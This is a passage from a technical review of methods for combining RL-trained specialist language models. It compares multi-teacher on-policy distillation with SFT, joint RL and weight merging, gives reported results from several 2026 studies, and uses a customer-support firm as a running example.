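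Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, found the opposite imbalance in Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, where instruction following had too much influence. The instruction-following teacher's grades were 2.3 to 4.4 times as spread out as those of the whole batch, while the mathematics teacher's were about half as spread out. In the 4-billion-parameter model, instruction following supplied 94% of the combined gradient at the start of training. The students gained nothing in mathematics under the main evaluation setting, even though the mathematics specialist had something to teach them.

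Their method, DN-MOPD, multiplies the grades in each domain by

w_d = σ_all / σ_d, limited to between 0.25 and 4

where σ_d is the standard deviation of the grades in domain d and σ_all that of the whole batch. If a domain's grades have twice the standard deviation of the batch, for instance, the method halves them. Instruction following usually ended up at the lower limit of 0.25, while mathematics received a weight of about 1.5 to 2.1. Average scores rose by 1.17 to 2.36 points, depending on the size of the model.

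Most of the improvement came from reducing the weight of instruction following. This change alone raised the mathematics score by about three points, while increasing only the weight of mathematics helped less. For the two larger models, fixed weights of 2 for mathematics, 1 for coding and 0.25 for instruction following worked about as well as recalculating the weights for every batch.

One of these methods multiplies instruction-following grades by more than 30, and the other divides them by four. The difference probably comes largely from how the two groups calculate the loss. Gao and colleagues average over all tokens, which gives longer answers more weight. Li and colleagues average within each answer and then across answers, so every answer counts equally and each token in a short answer counts for more. If the support firm trained on equal numbers of 100-token refund replies and 2,500-token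 order investigations, refunds would receive about 4% of the weight under Gao's method and 50% under Li's. The firm would have to measure the balance in its own training run before correcting it.

Li and colleagues also tried averaging the specialists' probabilities and choosing a specialist based on the student's current answer, but neither consistently improved on choosing the specialist by the prompt's label.

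### Merging weights

If all the specialists started from the same model, a developer can combine their weights directly. Let θ₀ be the starting model's weights and θ_d those of the specialist for domain d. With D specialists, simple averaging gives

θ = (1/D) Σ θ_d

Task arithmetic instead adds up the changes that RL made:

θ = θ₀ + λ Σ (θ_d − θ₀)

where λ controls how much of the change to apply. Suppose RL on refunds raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.56, and RL on order lookups left it at 0.50. Averaging gives 0.53, which is only half of the change. Task arithmetic with λ = 1 gives the full 0.56. But if both specialists had raised the weight to 0.56, task arithmetic would give 0.62, further than either specialist had gone.

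Both methods take hardly any computation. In three experiments with three specialists each, the methods recovered the following shares of the specialists' gains:

| Method | Ma and colleagues, 30B | Gao and colleagues, 3B | Li and colleagues, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging weights | 33% | 33% | 37% |
| Task arithmetic | 86% | 72% | 74% |
| Joint RL | 88% | 49% | – |
| RL on one domain after another | 78% | – | – |
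| Plain MOPD | 94% | 36% | 27% |
| MOPD with balancing | – | 83% | 53% |

The last column is calculated from the reported scores, and the studies average over domains in slightly different ways, so small differences between columns mean little. Averaging the specialists' weights recovered about a third each time. This may be because averaging three specialists keeps a third of each one's change in weights, although ability doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to that change.

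Task arithmetic did surprisingly well, beating plain MOPD in two of the three experiments. In the third column it also beat DN-MOPD, though SFT on the specialists' answers scored higher than both. Li and colleagues trained MOPD for a fairly short 80 updates, with training answers of at most 8,192 tokens, so longer training might change the ranking. Even so, a firm that already has specialists could try task arithmetic before paying for distillation.

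A team that merges specialists' weights would have to test the merged model carefully. In Xiaomi's experiment, task arithmetic, a weight-merging method, recovered all of the gain in instruction following but only 73% of the gain in mathematics, and the result depended on the merging coefficients. Weight merging also can't combine models with different architectures, such as some of those DeepSeek uses as teachers.

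### Running RL on all domains

A developer can also train a single model on all the domains, without specialists. Joint RL combines prompts from every domain into one training set and scores each attempt with the reward for that prompt's domain. Cascade RL trains the model on one domain after another. Neither needs a merging step, but a serious failure can force the developer to restart the whole run.

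Joint RL was the best alternative to MOPD in Xiaomi's experiment, and its recovery was fairly even across domains. Cascade RL's recovery was much less even. Ma and colleagues trained first on instruction following, then on mathematics and finally on software engineering. The final model retained 98% of the gain in instruction following but only 57% of the gain in mathematics, where performance fell during the software engineering stage. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, joint RL recovered 49%, more than plain MOPD but far less than the balanced version.

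In *M3OPD-Reasoner*, Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2026) found that joint RL can also be useful after MOPD. They trained specialists from Qwen3.5-9B for scientific questions about images, for image perception and for video, using GSPO, a variant of GRPO. After MOPD, a single student closely matched each specialist in its domain and, on average, outperformed a model trained with joint RL on the same 193,000 prompts. They then trained the student further with joint RL on those prompts, and it improved again.

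## Does the student need to train on its own attempts?

MOPD needs new answers from the student throughout training, while SFT reuses a fixed collection of the specialists' answers. Xiaomi's results suggest that the student's own text is worth generating, since MOPD recovered 12 points more of the specialists' gains than SFT did. But in a later, more tightly controlled comparison, SFT did about as well as MOPD in a fraction of the computing time. That result holds for students that share a base model with their teachers. The evidence is more mixed when one student has to learn several kinds of long conversation, or when it can't do what its teachers do.

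### How mistakes compound

The main argument for training on the student's own text predates language models. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) recounts Ross and Bagnell's analysis of a student that imitates an expert and errs with probability ε at each step while on the expert's path. Over H steps, the total loss can grow as fast as H²ε, because the student's first mistake takes it into a situation that its training data doesn't cover, where it is likely to make more.

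Suppose the support firm's model needs 20 steps to investigate a missing order, and has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step as long as the investigation has gone as it did in the teachers' examples. If the model recovers from a mistake immediately, it takes 0.2 wrong steps on average. If one wrong lookup makes every later step wrong too, the average is about 2.0. Doubling the investigation to 40 steps doubles the first average to 0.4 and nearly quadruples the second to 7.2.

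The classic remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, in which the student acts and the expert then shows what the student should have done in the situations it reached. The student's total error then grows only in proportion to H, if the expert can recover from the student's mistakes. Lu cites DAgger as an inspiration for OPD.

But H² describes the worst case, and a language model that has made a mistake can sometimes correct it. Foster and colleagues, whose work Zhang and colleagues build on, also showed that methods like DAgger need no fewer examples in the worst case than SFT with its usual loss, as long as the student can represent the expert. So experiments are needed to show how large the problem is in practice.

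### Thinking Machines' experiments

Lu tested OPD on mathematics and on an assistant for company documents. For mathematics, the starting point was Qwen3-8B-Base after SFT on 400,000 prompts, with answers written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B. It scored 60% on AIME 2024. From there, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so each further gain cost more than the last. Lu compared three ways of getting to about 70%:

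| Method | AIME 2024 | Additional cost | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| More SFT, up to 2 million prompts | about 70% | 4.9 × 10²¹ operations, including the teacher's writing | Extrapolation |
| RL | 67.6% | 17,920 GPU-hours | The Qwen team's report on a similar model |
| OPD | 70% | 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, including the teacher's grading | Lu's own run |

By this estimate, OPD takes about 1/30 of the computation of further SFT. If the teacher's answers already exist, as they did here, the figure is about 1/9, or 1/18 in GPU time because grading runs efficiently in parallel. The Qwen team had reported a similar saving over RL, with OPD reaching 74.4% in a tenth of the GPU-hours.

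Lu measured only the OPD run directly, and OPD and SFT had different teachers. QwQ-32B wrote the SFT answers, while Qwen3-8B did the grading for OPD because it worked slightly better than the planned 32-billion-parameter model. Lu still calculated the compute as if the larger model had done the grading. SFT can certainly exceed 70%. Lu mentions an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 86% after DeepSeek distilled it from R1's text, though DeepSeek didn't report how many prompts this took.

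In another experiment, Lu trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. OPD brought the copy to the teacher's AIME score in under 10 steps, using an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute. The copy came close to the teacher's score even when all 5,120 of its attempts were at a single mathematics problem. Lu interprets this to mean that RL uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, which takes little compute to copy once found. The experiment didn't include SFT, so it doesn't show that the copying has to be on-policy.

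The company assistant is closer to what a support firm might want. Lu fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on internal documents, which taught it facts but made it worse at following instructions:

| Model | Questions about the company | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After SFT on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After SFT on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after OPD | 41% | 83% |

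Lu included the chat answers, which Qwen3-8B had written itself, to preserve the model's behaviour, but no mixture preserved all of it. For the last row, the original Qwen3-8B graded the fine-tuned model's answers to general prompts. This restored most of the lost ability, and the model kept all of its new knowledge. A firm could likewise teach a model its refund rules by SFT and then use the original model to restore lost abilities, without having to design a reward.

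SFT on a model's own answers can harm the model. When Lu fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered text, the model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. Lu suggests that sampling errors gradually moved the model away from the version that wrote the text.

### A comparison with separate tuning

In October 2026, Xie and colleagues at Apple and Duke University published the most direct test of whether MOPD is worth the resources it takes. They used RL to train two sets of three specialists from each of four models: Qwen3-1.7B, Ministral-3-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B. The mixed set covered mathematics, instruction following and writing database queries. The agentic set covered three kinds of multi-turn task: database queries, household tasks in the text-based world ALFWorld, and shopping in the simulated store WebShop.

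They then used four methods to distill each set into a student that started from the same weights as its teachers had. The first two were SFT and MOPD. The third, soft-label distillation, used the same text as SFT but trained on the teacher's full probabilities at each position. The fourth, a hybrid, had the student write each response but took the preceding conversation from a teacher's recording, so it needed no live environment. All four methods used the same prompts, and a teacher had produced a successful attempt at each one.

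The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, got a separate search for every method, model and set of teachers, with up to five values each. The researchers chose checkpoints on validation data, tested them on eleven benchmarks, and repeated the distillation runs with three random seeds. The results below include joint RL and the best merge of the specialists' weights. The third column averages the reported recovery over all eight combinations of model and set:

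| Method | Recovery, Qwen3-8B, mixed | Recovery, Qwen3-8B, agentic | Recovery, average | Change on other tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 98.2% | 99.0% | 97.0% | −3.6 |
| Soft-label distillation | 97.3% | 97.6% | 97.0% | −4.0 |
| Hybrid | 96.9% | 97.8% | 96.6% | −3.3 |
| MOPD | 97.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | −2.5 |
| Merged weights | 98.9% | 99.0% | 92.3% | −2.7 |
| Joint RL | 102.3% | 100.3% | 98.6% | −1.1 |

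SFT beat MOPD in four of the eight combinations and lost in the other four. Either method could still have a small advantage that these results are too noisy to show, since SFT's 98.2% has a standard deviation of 5.6 points across seeds. MOPD caused slightly less forgetting on average, but more in some combinations.

The largest of these models has 8 billion parameters, while MiMo-V2-Flash, on which Xiaomi used MOPD, has 309 billion. Two sets of teachers are also a narrow sample of what developers might want to combine. The tie also depends on the shared starting point, because the methods' results differed when Xie and colleagues used 8-billion-parameter teachers for the 1.7-billion-parameter student.

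### What the student's own text costs

Training Qwen3-8B on the mixed set took 25.9 GPU-hours with SFT and 383.3 with MOPD, or 14.8 times as many. On the agentic set, SFT took 18.0 GPU-hours and MOPD took 415.8, or 23.1 times as many. Nearly all of the difference comes from generating the student's attempts, which, including any waiting for the environment, took up 86.5% of each MOPD step on the mixed set and 92.5% on the agentic set. The teachers' grading took at most 2.6%.

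These figures leave out the compute used to collect the teachers' answers for SFT, which was 13.6 GPU-hours for the mixed set and 45.3 for the agentic one. Including it lowers the ratios to about 9.7 and 6.6. That is slightly unfair to SFT, because MOPD took its prompts from the same collection. A firm also needs to collect the answers only once, however many times it trains. With five runs of each method to find a good learning rate, MOPD would use about 13 times as much compute as SFT on the mixed set and 15 times as much on the agentic set. None of these figures includes the RL that produced the teachers.

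Lu found that OPD needed many times less compute than SFT, and Xie and colleagues found the opposite. The results differ partly because SFT needed different amounts of text. Lu's student would have had to train on an estimated 1.6 million more prompts to gain ten points. The students in the same-base study came close to their teachers with roughly 12,000 successful attempts for the mixed set and 7,000 for the agentic set, going by the batch sizes and number of updates. The units also matter. Lu counted arithmetic operations, which leave out the large share of a processor's capacity that sits idle while a model generates one token at a time. GPU-hours include that idle capacity.

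### SFT needs tuning and a filter

Changing only the learning rate moved SFT's validation score for Qwen3-8B by up to 8.5 points on the mixed set and 11.3 on the agentic set. SFT's best rate was 1.6 to 13 times MOPD's across all eight combinations. Using MOPD's best rate for both methods will therefore tend to make SFT look worse than it is.

Discarding the teachers' failed attempts raised SFT's recovery by 6.5 points on the mixed set and 7.0 on the agentic set. Soft-label distillation gained about half as much. The two methods that train on the student's text gained only 0.5 to 1.6 points, which makes sense because they use the prompt from a failed attempt but don't copy its answer.

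So SFT's tie with MOPD depends on having a verifier to filter the teachers' answers. Going by these gains, unfiltered SFT would trail MOPD by about five or six points of recovery. The support firm can filter refund decisions if it knows the right ones, but then it would already have most of what it needs to run RL on them. If it can't check the teachers' answers, the case for letting the teachers grade the student is stronger.

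### Joint RL and merged weights

Joint RL had the highest average recovery in the study and did the least damage to other tasks. A recovery above 100% means the single model beat the best specialists overall. In these experiments, distillation saved developers from training on every domain at once, but it didn't produce a better model than joint RL. The cost comparison covers only the distillation methods, so it can't show whether distillation or joint RL is cheaper.

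Merging the specialists' weights recovered an average of 99% of their gains for Qwen3-8B and 87% for Qwen3-1.7B. It did better on the mixed set (97%) than on the agentic set (88%), where the specialists' skills overlapped more. Choosing how much of each specialist to add takes repeated testing. For Qwen3-8B on the mixed set, a mathematics coefficient of 1.3 recovered 83% of the specialist's gain in mathematics, but 1.6 produced a loss larger than that entire gain.

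### Four published comparisons, repeated

Xie and colleagues also repeated the comparison between SFT and OPD from four earlier studies. One was *Open-MOPD*, by Gao and colleagues. The other three each distil a single larger teacher into a smaller student and propose variations on OPD. SKD mixes the student's tokens with the teacher's, TCOD gradually hands more of a task over to the student, and ReOPD starts the student from recorded teacher histories. The repetitions tested only plain SFT and OPD, with SFT tuned and trained on filtered answers:

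| Study | Task | SFT, repeated | OPD, repeated | OPD's lead, published | OPD's lead, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Open-MOPD* | Mathematics, code, instructions | 32.1 | 32.6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| SKD | School mathematics | 22.3 | 25.1 | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| TCOD | Household tasks | 75.2 | 78.0 | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| ReOPD | Mathematics with Python | 54.6 | 54.7 | 6.0 | 0.1 |

Some of the original gaps came from details unrelated to whose text the student learns from. SKD's released code trained SFT to predict the questions as well as the answers, and used the same learning rate for both methods. For TCOD, the software's default format trained SFT on only the last message of each episode. When the researchers trained it on every action, SFT reached 65.7% before tuning, compared with the published 28.8%.

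OPD kept a real lead over SFT in both the SKD and TCOD studies. In SKD, filtering lowered SFT's score from 23.1 to 22.3 because it removed the problems the teacher had failed and did not replace them. OPD leads unfiltered SFT by 2.0 points in that study. Both studies use a teacher larger than the student, as a firm often would.

The repetitions have weaknesses too. For every study except SKD, the researchers chose settings using the same benchmarks they report. *Open-MOPD*'s published SFT baseline was trained on other models' unfiltered answers, so the improved version changes the teacher as well as the tuning. Xiaomi's comparison isn't among the four, and nobody has yet shown how much of its 12-point gap would remain if it were repeated in the same way.

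### How low loss can keep errors from spreading

SFT might avoid compounding errors for a reason that Xie and colleagues set out mathematically. Let P_T and P_S be the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to complete attempts at a task. The log probability of an attempt is a sum over its tokens, and the environment responds in the same way to both models, so the KL divergence between whole attempts is also a sum:

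L = KL(P_T‖P_S) = E[ Σₜ KL( q(·|sₜ) ‖ π(·|sₜ) ) ]

where the average is over the teacher's attempts. L is the SFT loss summed over an attempt, minus the part due to the teacher's own randomness. The success rates of the two models can't differ by more than the total variation distance between P_T and P_S, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence. Therefore

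|teacher's success rate − student's success rate| ≤ √(L/2)

L is measured only on the teacher's text, but it also limits how badly the student can do when generating its own. The student reaches an unfamiliar situation only after producing a token that the teacher would rarely produce, and a student with a very small L rarely produces such tokens.

L adds up over tokens, so the guarantee weakens as attempts get longer. At an average of 0.0001 per token, a 200-token attempt gives L = 0.02 and a gap of at most 10 percentage points. The limit rises to about 32 points at 2,000 tokens and 100 points at 20,000, which rules nothing out. The guarantee would therefore cover a short refund reply but not a long investigation with pages of reasoning.

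The true gap can be much smaller than the limit. In the 20-step investigation, the student has an 18% chance of making at least one mistake, while the formula's limit is 32 points. Zhang and colleagues compared two real models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it. The difference in their answer lengths alone implies a total variation distance of at least 30%, but their accuracy on AIME problems differed by only 5.5 points.

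The same formula holds for MOPD if L is the reverse KL summed over the student's attempts, so it gives neither method an advantage. It explains how SFT can succeed despite the mismatch between training and use, if the loss gets low enough. A student with the same base model as its teacher can in principle reach zero loss in one domain, but this isn't guaranteed for several domains at once.

### When the student can't represent its teacher

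Zhang and colleagues argue that the student's ability to represent the teacher matters more than compounding errors. They trained models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters with RL on a number puzzle, school mathematics and competition mathematics, then distilled each one back into the model it started from. SFT matched the RL-trained teacher every time, and OPD was no more accurate and no faster than SFT. This supports the result from Apple and Duke with different models, although each student had only one teacher.

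On the puzzle and school mathematics, they also tried SFT on text from other sources, using ready-made solutions and answers from the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The students performed much worse than those sources. These experiments show a weakness of SFT, but they don't show that OPD would fix it, because they didn't include OPD from the same sources.

The theoretical argument fills part of the gap. Imagine that the teacher nearly always resolves a billing dispute with a compact calculation that the student can't reproduce, and in one answer out of 100 works through the bill line by line, which the student could learn. SFT then has to collect about 100 answers for each useful one. In general, let C be the largest ratio between the probability that the best achievable student gives to an answer and the probability that the teacher gives to it. For N answers and a set of |Π| possible students,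 Zhang and colleagues prove that in the hardest cases the shortfall in success is at least on the order of

C · log|Π| / N

up to a maximum of 1. This holds for any method that learns only from the teacher's answers, and even for tasks with a single step, where errors have no chance to compound. When the student can represent a perfect teacher, C is 1.

With OPD, the student can write out the line-by-line calculation and have the teacher grade it. That helps only if, among the answers the student can actually write, the teacher grades correct ones above wrong ones. If the teacher penalizes a long calculation more than a wrong total, OPD will push the student the wrong way. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) makes a related theoretical case for OPD when the expert's feedback is noisy. It also points out that the student's text can be unfamiliar to the teacher, which can make the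 teacher's grades less useful.

The theory doesn't determine which method to choose for a weaker student. When Xie and colleagues used larger teachers, SFT recovered more of the teachers' gains than MOPD did, but also caused much more forgetting.

### Combining customer-service tasks

*Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments closest to the support firm's situation. Two of the four tasks simulate customer service, one for an airline (including refunds) and one for a telecom company. The other two are the games sudoku and mastermind. The researchers trained a specialist for each task with RL, then combined the four specialists into a student from the same model family, at 8 and 30 billion parameters.

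Most tasks survived SFT well, but telecom did not. The scores below are the probability that four separate attempts at a telecom case all succeed, a strict test of consistency:

| Method | 8B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom specialist trained with RL | 67.8% | 76.4% |
| SFT on the telecom specialist's answers only | 67.7% | 74.7% |
| SFT on all four specialists' answers | 64.9% | 65.8% |
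| OPD from all four specialists | 58.3% | 72.2% |
| SFT, then OPD, from all four | 69.4% | 74.7% |

SFT worked when telecom was the only task, so Wang and colleagues rule out compounding errors as the main cause of the decline. They blame SFT's forward KL divergence, which makes the student average between the specialists' ways of working when it lacks the capacity to learn them all. OPD lets the student settle on fewer, but it needs a student that can already make reasonable attempts, which may be why OPD did badly on its own.

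They tested this explanation on the airline and telecom tasks alone, where SFT had lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's telecom score to 57.9%. The score rose to 67.0% when they removed the tokens that clashed with the usual output of an already successful combined model, about 18% of the total, and collected more data to make up for them. This supports the explanation, but a firm would need the combined model before it could use the method.

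Doubling the telecom data but not the airline data was a simpler remedy, and it raised the score to 65.3%. Doubling both hardly helped. On telecom alone, repeating one answer per prompt gave poor results, while using 16 different answers per prompt gave good, stable ones. Wang and colleagues' dataset keeps every attempt the specialists made, including the failures, so filtering it and trying a wider range of settings might have closed more of the gap.

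Other ways of combining the four tasks did worse on telecom. Joint RL after SFT became unstable, and the 8-billion-parameter model's best checkpoint scored 54.9%. Averaging the weights of all four specialists reduced the telecom score to zero, apparently because the airline specialist had moved much further from the base model than the others. Both methods did far better at Apple and Duke, so a firm would need to test either one on its own tasks before relying on it.

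A firm can use SFT first and then OPD. After SFT, the OPD phase for all four tasks took 30 steps of 256 attempts each, so the student wrote fewer than 8,000 attempts. The student can also start from merged weights instead of SFT. In experiments with several teachers, Kim, Jang and colleagues (*No Pain, More Gain*, 2026) found that a student made this way can perform worse than an SFT-trained student before MOPD but better after it.

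### What the teacher contributes

The argument for OPD depends on the assumption that the student improves because the teacher's grades are informative. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) question this. They took correct and incorrect answers to mathematics problems from Qwen3-1.7B and checked whether three larger teachers graded the tokens of the final answer in the right direction. The teacher with 4 billion parameters got the direction wrong 30.6% of the time, and the teacher with 235 billion got it wrong 50.6% of the time. The largest teacher gave unfavorable grades to nearly everything the student wrote, whether it was correct or not.

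These figures probably exaggerate how unreliable the grades are. In an example from Lu, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalizes the phrases that lead to the wrong answer, but not the answer itself, which follows predictably from them. A grade on the final answer alone would miss the useful penalties on those earlier phrases.

The training experiments are harder to dismiss. Students improved about equally whether Ding and Zhang trained them on all the attempts, only those with misleading grades, or only those without. Training on the 20% of tokens that the student gave the lowest probability worked as well as training on all of them. Ding and Zhang then dropped the teacher and gave each of these tokens the same grade of −0.5. The student still improved about as much as with OPD, but it collapsed when the fixed grade was +0.2.

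They turned this into a method called OPSA, which penalizes unlikely tokens more heavily where the student is more uncertain. It uses no teacher, reward or correct answers. On AIME 2024, it raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 13.4% to 48.9%, compared with 32.1% for OPD from the 4-billion-parameter teacher and 34.0% for GRPO.

Those runs all started with the model's long reasoning mode switched off. With the mode on, the model already scores 46.6% before OPSA training, which raises the score only to 52.5%. During OPSA training, the answers grew longer and contained more words such as "wait". When Ding and Zhang excluded the positions where such words were likely, most of the gain disappeared. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from bringing back a way of reasoning the model had already learned.

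This makes OPD results on small reasoning models weaker evidence that the student learned a skill from the teacher, and it suggests that part of the benefit comes from training on the student's own text, regardless of what grades it. It is less relevant where the student has something new to learn, such as how many days a customer has to return an order, because penalizing unlikely tokens can't teach that.

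## Learning from larger or unrelated teachers

Most firms have no RL-trained specialist models of their own. A support firm would more likely collect answers from another company's model, such as a large open-weight model or a closed one behind a paid service. That teacher may handle refunds far better than the student, but it may also use a different tokenizer and solve problems in ways that a small model can't copy, and its provider may hide its reasoning. SFT can still bring the student close to the teacher on the target tasks, but it sometimes makes the student much worse at other tasks.

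### Different tokenizers and hidden outputs

Different tokenizers in the teacher and student are a problem for OPD but not for SFT, which needs only the teacher's text. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) distinguishes the difficulty of different vocabularies from that of tokens ending at different places in the text.

Suppose the teacher has single tokens for "refund", "replacement" and "credit", and gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as the next word. The student has a token for "credit", but builds the other two words from "re" and a second token. The paper's method assigns each teacher token's probability to the longest student token that it starts with, so the student's target is 0.9 for "re" and 0.1 for "credit". But once the student has written "re", it is in the middle of a teacher token, and the teacher has no ordinary prediction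 for whether "fund" or "placement" should follow.

The simplest solution is to grade only the positions where one student token covers exactly the same text as one teacher token, which *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls a strict match. This discards the teacher's grades at all other positions. *SimCT* (2026) recovers some of these grades by mapping both models' predictions to a common set of units. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) handles the half-finished word by training the total probability of the student tokens that would complete it. It reports gains in mathematics, coding and science, including with a trillion-parameter teacher and a 35-billion-parameter student. OPD is therefore still possible when the tokenizers differ, though it is more complicated.

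A closed teacher is a harder case because it may return no probabilities to convert. It may also hide its reasoning, and in the medical experiment with SDFT, ordinary SFT on answers without reasoning made a reasoning model worse. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) prompts the teacher for a brief solution and then for an expanded version, which gives the student worked steps to learn from. The method uses only text that any user of the teacher can see. But an explanation written after the fact may not resemble the search that found the answer, including its false starts. Some providers also restrict training on their models' outputs.

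### An 8B teacher and a 1.7B student

In their same-base study, Xie and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between SFT and MOPD. They then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-1.7B as the student and RL-trained specialists made from Qwen3-8B as the teachers. The methods now came apart:

| Method | Recovery, mixed tasks | Change on other tasks, in points | Recovery, agentic tasks | Change on other tasks, in points |
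|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.5% | −9.2 | 99.3% | −14.8 |
| Soft-label distillation | 88.6% | −8.4 | 93.0% | −11.7 |
| Hybrid | 80.9% | −3.0 | 78.9% | −1.1 |
| MOPD | 77.4% | −2.3 | 73.3% | −3.3 |

SFT's 99.3% covers only the three agentic tasks that the teachers had trained on. The other column averages eight benchmarks in mathematics, instruction following, science and general knowledge. A support model with this profile might look up orders as well as its teacher but ignore a request to reply in two sentences. SFT lost 5.4 points on these benchmarks when the teachers were the same size as the student, and nearly three times as much with the larger teachers.

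The tuning also favoured recovery, because Xie and colleagues chose checkpoints only by their accuracy on the target tasks, without considering how well the student kept its other abilities. A different learning rate might have preserved much of those abilities with slightly less recovery.

Recovery figures for different teachers aren't directly comparable either, because each is a percentage of those teachers' own gains. MOPD recovered 96.8% with small teachers and 73.3% with large ones, but a student could still improve more with the large teachers if their gains were sufficiently bigger.

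SFT does not always recover more than OPD from a larger teacher, either. OPD kept a small lead over SFT in two of the three published larger-teacher comparisons that Xie and colleagues repeated. The teacher's own score did not reliably predict how well the students did. On school mathematics, the teacher scored 58.6%, more than twice either student's score, while on household tasks both students scored within ten points of the teacher's 84.3%.

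### What makes a teacher compatible

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, investigated why OPD from a stronger teacher sometimes fails completely. Their main student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. One teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was the same model after further RL. The other was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model from the same distillation, which scored slightly higher than JustRL in mathematics. The student closed more than 80% of the gap to its teacher when trained with JustRL, but didn't improve with the 7-billion-parameter model.

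They then made JustRL the student. Distilling it from its own pre-RL version erased its gains from RL, as expected. Distilling it from the 7-billion-parameter model lowered its performance to almost the same level, although that teacher scored higher than JustRL. OPD trains the student to write as the teacher would, and the feedback from these two teachers on the student's text was apparently nearly the same. A firm could therefore make its model worse by distilling from a model with a better score.

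Li and colleagues propose two conditions for success. First, the teacher must know something the student hasn't already learned from similar data. The 7-billion-parameter model did become a useful teacher for the 1.5-billion-parameter one after further RL. Second, the two models must reason in compatible ways, which Li and colleagues measure by how often the same tokens appear among both models' most likely choices.

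To test compatibility, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately with two 4-billion-parameter teachers that had broadly similar scores. One was Qwen's ordinary chat version, and the other was a base model trained directly with GRPO. The GRPO teacher agreed more with the student's likely tokens at the start and produced the better student. The chat teacher eventually reached a similar level of agreement with its student, but that student remained less accurate.

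SFT can repair some of this mismatch. OPD worked much better when the student had first trained on 200,000 of the chat teacher's answers than when it started from the untouched base model. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better compatibility and how much from the extra examples, but either explanation supports running SFT before OPD, as the customer-service experiments did.

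The teacher's grades also become less useful as an answer gets longer. Li and colleagues had a teacher take over from the student partway through long mathematics answers. The teacher's continuations were 37 percentage points more accurate than the student's after 1,000 tokens, but only two points more accurate after 16,000. Training worked best with answers limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens and tended to collapse late in the run at 10,000 or 15,000. Refund replies are well within the useful range, but long investigations might not be.

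### Choosing a teacher, or several

Picking the highest-scoring teacher isn't reliable for SFT either. For *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on building a dataset of reasoning examples. In a typical run, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 answers and tested it on eight benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although it scored lower on the target benchmarks.

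In *Merge-of-Thought Distillation*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2025) found something similar when they compared single teachers with a pool of four. They took about 200 mathematics problems and collected a correct solution to each from QwQ, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. They trained students of three sizes on each teacher's solutions separately and then on all the solutions together.

Their own method, Merge-of-Thought, keeps the teachers apart during training. It makes four copies of the student, fine-tunes each on one teacher's solutions for 50 steps, averages the copies' weights, and starts again from the average. After five rounds, the average is the final model. The idea is that changes common to all four copies survive the averaging, while one teacher's quirks shrink to a quarter of their size. Average scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 were:

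| Training data | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.5% | 74.6% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 only | 64.0% | 70.9% | 73.7% |
| Best single teacher | 71.9% | 77.0% | 78.7% |
| All four teachers, pooled | 72.5% | 75.9% | 76.7% |
| Merge-of-Thought | 74.5% | 78.1% | 80.6% |

On both sets of problems, pooling the teachers beat the best single teacher only for the smallest student. Training on R1's outputs made every student worse, even though R1 itself scored 74.9%, higher than the 8-billion-parameter student. R1 was also the only teacher from outside the students' Qwen family. That may be why it made them worse, but one such teacher isn't enough to show this.

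Merge-of-Thought scored highest in every column, though the comparison favours it. Its four copies took 1,000 training steps in total, while each other method took 250. Shen and colleagues also reported each method's score from whichever checkpoint did best on the test problems. There are only 60 problems, so each is worth about 1.7 points, and the gaps between pooling and the best teacher are about one problem.

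*Falcon-H1R* (2026), a report on a small reasoning model, found that mixing teachers across domains made the student's outputs less certain and its scores lower than those from the best single teacher. The report suggests that the teachers' reasoning styles may have conflicted. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) describes the reasoning of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models as concise and DeepSeek-R1's as more detailed. A student trained on both has to predict which style to follow at the start of each answer.

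In the Merge-of-Thought tests, all four teachers solved the same mathematics problems, so a second teacher could mainly add a different style. Several teachers may be more useful when they are good at different tasks, although mixing teachers across domains didn't help in *Falcon-H1R*. *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) observes that no single teacher is best in every domain, and that the most suitable one can change as the student learns. A support firm could train on refund decisions from one teacher and order lookups from another, but it should compare each mixture with the best single teacher to check that the extra teachers help.

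### Does SFT forget more than RL?

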